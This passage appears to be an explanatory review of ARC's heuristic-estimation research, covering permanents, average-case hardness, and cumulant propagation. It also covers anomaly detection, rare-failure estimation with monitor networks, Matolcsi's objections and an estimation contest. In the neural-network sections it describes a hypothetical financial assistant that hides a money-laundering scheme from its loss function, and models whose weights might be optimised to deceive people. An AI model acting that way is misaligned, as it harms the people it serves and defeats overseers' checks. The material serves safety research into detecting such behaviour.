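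But this merge is not accurate. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s, the permanent averages 0.5 and the multiplicative estimate averages about 0.41, counting the all-zero matrix as 0. Replacing the matrix sum with a version that never picks the same entry twice raises this average to 0.47, which is still too low. With normally distributed entries, the matrix sum can also be zero while the other two estimates are not, leaving the formula undefined. This kind of merge conflicts with accuracy in general, because accuracy concerns whether adding something to an estimate can improve it, whereas the merge works by multiplying.

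### Why the authors rejected accuracy

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Theorem 4.9 concerns exact weighted sums, which sampling approximates well unless the estimates overlap too strongly, so it is not decisive on its own. The permanent is stronger evidence, because regression fails there with only three estimates and easily calculated weights.

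They consider the choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation. The weights in the 2 × 2 example come from matrices with standard normal entries, only one in sixteen of which has no negative entry. Nothing in a given matrix determines which distribution to use. A heuristic estimator is meant to turn a state of knowledge into an estimate, so they accept an assumed distribution only as a temporary aid.

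They still think it plausible that some further property, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would rule out unreasonable estimators, but they had none to propose. Neyman's thesis contains another candidate, under which G would treat its earlier estimates as known numbers when they appear in a product. However, that property also involves nested estimates and probably has the same difficulties.

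### Lincoln's research on random inputs

Much of Lincoln's research is about whether problems stay hard when their inputs are random. An algorithm's worst-case running time is a guarantee for every input, including inputs designed to be difficult, but random inputs may be much easier. For example, Lincoln's thesis includes an algorithm for random logical formulas that was faster than any previously known. Cryptographers need problems that stay hard on random inputs, because they generate keys at random and nearly all of those keys must be hard to break. The thesis also describes a public-key cryptosystem that is secure if a certain problem is hard on average.

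One of Lincoln's main results is about counting small patterns in networks, or graphs. In a random graph, each pair of points is connected independently with a fixed probability. Dalirrooyfard, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams (2020) showed in *New Techniques for Proving Fine-Grained Average-Case Hardness* that for any pattern of fixed size, such as a triangle, counting its copies in a random graph takes essentially as long as counting them in the hardest graphs. The proof applies only to algorithms that are correct on all but a very small share of random graphs.

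The method relies on low-degree polynomials. Each possible connection in a graph is represented by a variable that is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it isn't. A triangle is present when the variables for its three sides are all 1, so the number of triangles is a sum of products of three variables, which is a polynomial of degree 3. To count the triangles in a difficult graph x, the method picks a random list of numbers r and runs the algorithm on x + r, x + 2r, x + 3r and x + 4r, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each of these inputs on its own looks completely random, so an algorithm that works on nearly all random inputs will probably get all four right. Along this line, the count is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the multiplier of r, so the four values determine it, and its value at zero is the count for x.

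These inputs contain numbers other than 0 and 1, so it takes further steps to turn them into random graphs. Boix-Adserà, Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs*, did this for cliques, which are groups of points that are all connected to each other. Dalirrooyfard and her co-authors extended the result to other patterns. Fu, Lincoln and Reyes (2025), in *Worst-Case and Average-Case Hardness of Hypercycle and Database Problems*, extended it again to connections that join more than two points and to database queries that count matching records. Counting is essential to these results because a random graph often contains so many copies of a small pattern that finding one is trivial.

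Like Lincoln's work, the 2024 paper uses a reduction, its hard problem is a counting problem, and it involves polynomials in random inputs, the hafnian and the permanent, whose degree is small compared with their number of terms. Lincoln's pattern-counting results concern algorithms that must solve a random input, whereas in Theorem 4.9 only the covariances are random. The two pairing structures that the algorithm receives are built to encode a formula, so the theorem leaves open whether typical structures are hard to merge. The scale of difficulty also differs. For a fixed k, checking every group of k points already counts a k-point pattern in polynomial time, about nᵏ steps, and researchers in Lincoln's field ask how far that exponent can fall.

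ARC researchers later took up the random version of such problems. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), Hilton, Robinson and colleagues aim for a low average squared error over random instances, instead of accuracy in the 2024 paper's sense, and compare their methods with random sampling. ARC reports roughly matching or beating sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at estimating the number of solutions to a random formula. Its method is further behind sampling on permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s.

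Crediting Lincoln with Theorem 4.9 because of her expertise would be a guess. Reductions from logical formulas are standard throughout theoretical computer science, the field in which Neyman also trained, and his thesis has a hardness proof based on the same kind of formula. Christiano, Hilton and Neyman wrote the 2026 work on random formulas and permanents with five others, not including Lincoln, so ARC evidently had people who could work on such problems without her.

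## From estimators to neural networks: rare failures and anomalous reasons

ARC's researchers study primes and permanents because they hope to apply the same kind of reasoning to neural networks. Developers mostly learn about a network by running it, and what they learn on one kind of input may not hold on another. Interpretability researchers examine the network's internals, but their methods usually assume that it represents information in a particular form and that people can understand the results. Formal proofs don't depend on human understanding, but ARC expects tight proofs about large networks to remain infeasible.

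Heuristic arguments might avoid both limits. A heuristic argument is a formal object that a computer can process, as a proof is, so no person has to understand it. It does not have to establish its conclusion with certainty, so a short argument might exist where no short proof does. The Alignment Research Center counts an argument as short if it is about as large as the model itself.

### Doing well for the wrong reason

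Developers might train a financial assistant, M, to buy stocks and move money between bank accounts, using inputs from a distribution D and a loss function L that gives low scores to good results. M's average loss is low because it makes good financial decisions. On a new input x*, its loss is low again, but this time because M has set up a money-laundering scheme that L does not detect. The losses alone would not reveal this difference. ARC calls x* a mechanistic anomaly because M does well on it for a different internal reason than usual.

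A heuristic estimator G might reveal it in three steps:

1. Find arguments Π that explain the low average loss. Without any arguments, G knows nothing about M's structure and should expect the high loss of a random network. Π is a good explanation if it brings G(E[L(x, M(x))] | Π), the estimated average over D, down to about the true figure.
2. Estimate the loss on the new input from the same arguments, by computing G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π).
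3. Compare this estimate with the actual loss. If both are low, the usual reasons also cover x*. If the estimate is high and the actual loss is low, M has done well for some reason missing from Π, and G flags the input.

In the example, Π would describe how M chooses investments. It would not cover laundering, because laundering did not contribute to M's training performance, so G would have no basis for predicting a good result on x*.

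The second step requires G to rely only on Π. An estimator that instead ran M and L on x* would find the actual loss every time, so it would never flag anything. The method also checks only whether M's reasons on x* differ from those in training, not whether they are good or bad. If M had laundered money throughout training, Π would have to cover that too, and G would not flag it. Conversely, G would flag an unfamiliar input that M handled by a new but harmless method. ARC researchers regard such false alarms as one of the more serious problems.

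### Failures too rare to sample

A second use concerns very rare failures. Let C be another network that checks M's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If catastrophes have probability p, it takes about 1/p runs to see one. If p is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 runs will include no catastrophes, the same result a perfectly safe model would give.

An estimator would work from the structure of M and C. Given arguments Π that explain both networks, G(E[C(M(x))] | Π) would estimate p, even if nobody had ever seen a catastrophe. G could also estimate the risk on a single input from a record of M's computation, which would help if C were too slow to check every output. C might well be slow, because ARC has considered using a weaker but trusted model as C and giving it much longer to think.

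In 2024, Gabriel Wu and ARC's Jacob Hilton tested early methods for estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular rare word or word fragment. One method extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers its neurons produce. The other, importance sampling, searched for inputs that trigger the rare output and adjusted the estimate to correct for the search. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best, so the experiments gave little evidence that analysing a network's internals would help.

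ARC's third proposed use is safe distillation, in which a fast model imitates a slow, trusted one. Given an explanation of why the two models agree in training, G would use the fast model's internal computation to predict the slow model's answer to a new input. G might then avoid the fast model's mistakes on inputs where that explanation no longer applies.

### Where the arguments would come from

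For all three uses, someone must already have found Π. ARC hopes to learn it by gradient descent while the network is being trained by the same method. This requires a way to score arguments, and a naive score would reward misleading ones, since even valid arguments can move an estimate away from the true value.

Surprise accounting, a proposal from ARC, scores an explanation by adding the bits needed to state it to the surprise that remains once it is taken into account. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on all 64 of its possible inputs. To someone who expected coin flips, this result carries 64 bits of surprise. An argument that takes 10 bits to state and makes the result certain reduces the total to 10. An argument that lists the outputs takes 64 bits to state, so it doesn't reduce the total. If someone searches a thousand arguments for a convenient one, specifying which one they picked takes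 about 10 bits, so the argument lowers the total only if it removes more surprise than that.

In 2024, ARC shifted most of its effort to activation modelling. An activation model would be a single statistical description of a network's activations, which researchers could use to answer many questions instead of collecting a separate argument for each quantity. A simple model might record each neuron's average and spread, but it would miss neurons that tend to be active together. Adding pairwise correlations would still miss patterns among three or more neurons. ARC wanted a class of models rich enough to express essentially any structural property of a network, but it did not have one.

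### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its plan. He gives the ambitious version of the plan roughly a 0% chance of working. ARC supported him in writing up his objections and links to them from its site.

Matolcsi worried mainly about facts that a model simply learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. An explanation of the network must therefore take some facts as given. But if it could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

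Demanding deeper explanations creates a different problem. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its available computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. He also doubted ARC's assumption that every mathematical pattern has a simple explanation. ARC's researchers had found no simple heuristic argument for the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about matrices of 1s and −1s that mathematicians widely expect to be true.

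ARC's reply in 2026 narrowed the first problem. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. For instance, its method should be able to use the rules of chess and the weights of both players to derive how much losing a queen hurts a chess-playing network's chances, more accurately than by playing out games. The method would take only facts about outside data as given, and would prefer simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack" to ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer adds another reason to treat the model differently from outside data, which is that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the outside world in that way.

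In the reply, ARC also drops the idea of choosing which facts deserve an explanation. It now imagines a single explanation about as large as the network, and an estimator that can use more or less computing time on each question. The estimator would use the extra computing time to handle unimportant details. This plan is clearer and easier to prove wrong than the one Matolcsi criticised, but it requires a complete account of the network's computation, and ARC finds even tiny trained networks difficult.

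### The Matching Sampling Principle

In 2025, Neyman and others at ARC set a goal easier to measure than the 2024 paper's conditions. The Matching Sampling Principle is a conjecture that for any architecture and any desired precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. Researchers can test a candidate estimator on one architecture at a time by comparing its error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. The choice of distribution, which had troubled Christiano and his co-authors, is less arbitrary here because developers normally start training a network from random weights.

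Winer concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to a network's parts. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimate must not rely on them doing so in general.

Winer's example uses the Liouville function λ, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and their values add up to 10. Sampling gives an estimate of 10/100, or 0.1. A mechanistic estimator starts at 0 and assumes that the values are unrelated, so checking some doesn't change its estimate for the others. Its estimate of the average is 10/2³⁰, almost exactly 0. If the values behave like coin flips, the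 true average will typically be about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better.

Winer says the presumption that the values are unrelated is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. More precisely, the hypothesis implies that the sum of the values grows hardly faster than the square root of the number of values, as a sum of coin flips would. His post predates the November 2026 proof of the hypothesis.

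The example follows the same pattern as the square-root digits, where computing one digit changed only that digit's share of the estimate. According to Winer, many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that are "subjectively uncorrelated", meaning that a reasoner with limited computing power would see no connection between them. The 2024 paper used this idea in error orthogonality, which requires that G's errors be subjectively uncorrelated with its estimates. Winer now also applies the idea to safety. Many neurons together can hold a deceptive plan even though no single neuron can, so he wants to break a network into simple pieces that can't coordinate.

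### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's most developed example is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks made of successive layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in the most common version, replaces negative results with 0. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a given network with random weights when its inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

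The average output of a first-layer neuron is easy to calculate without running the network on any inputs. If a neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, the sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and replacing negative values with 0 gives an average of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Later layers are harder because the outputs of the first are no longer normal and many of them are correlated. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm updates them at each layer until it reaches the output. The 2022 paper had already introduced this method, called cumulant propagation, for calculations made of additions and multiplications.

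Stopping the series early should be safe in a wide network, because the covariance between two different neurons is usually small, about 1/√n for width n, and its higher powers quickly become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink as the network widens. Wu and colleagues had to correct separately for terms in which a neuron repeats, and when they removed these corrections, the error stopped falling with width.

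With the corrections, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ when the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, they prove that sampling needs more computation than their best version, by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers neurons whose output is a polynomial of their input, though the experiments mostly used standard neurons.

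At width 256 and with the same amount of computation, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to have more error than sampling at K = 4.

They also tested rare events by estimating how often a neuron's weighted sum would exceed 3 in a network with four hidden layers. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and sampling on that budget does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, the method's typical error was under 30% of the true value, and the method beat every alternative they tried down to nearly 1 in 57 million. In these random networks, very small probabilities did not get lost in the estimator's noise, which Matolcsi and others had worried would happen.

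The UK's Alignment Project, whose advisory board includes Lincoln, helped fund the research.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

To find methods that work on networks with more layers, ARC launched a public contest in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants received the weights of random MLPs and had to estimate their average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

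The first phase went against that expectation. Its networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. The survey does not cover the top teams, which had not published their methods.

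For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to help methods like cumulant propagation compete. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. The change reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer networks on which their method had already done well.

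Mechanistic methods did much better on these networks. *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that ranked tenth of 139 on 10 September. It scored about 200 times better than sampling, and Anthropic's Claude wrote all of its code under the participant's direction. This supports ARC's results for wide networks, but the contest had been redesigned to suit the method, so it provides little evidence about deep ones.

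Submissions closed on 17 October. Under AIcrowd's rules, the prizes depend on a further run with unseen networks, so the September standings do not determine which method won.

### Watching a network learn

Random networks are only a starting point, because the dangerous behaviour that ARC worries about would come from training. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because their guarantees apply only to random weights. They suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part selected by training plus a random remainder.

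ARC plans to identify the structured part as it forms. In Winer's outline, a monitor would detect each new structure during training and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. This advice would play the role that Π played in the 2024 paper. The estimator would then calculate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and developers would train the model to reduce it. They would also need a mathematical definition of the behaviour they want, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the plan.

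Looking only at the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals, roughly, nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights hid its workings this well, no efficient analysis of them could succeed in general, but someone who had watched the training could still have recorded each structure before it became unreadable. Needing to watch the training makes the plan harder to adopt. As Matolcsi points out, a company that only fine-tunes an older model might have to train a new one from scratch.

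It is also unclear what form the advice should take. Winer discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce the network, but running it would take as long as the original training. Useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and Winer writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

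Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and mostly on hold. Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he cannot explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues still think it is possible. In the meantime, they are trying to understand why models achieve low loss, which is the first step of the 2024 proposal.
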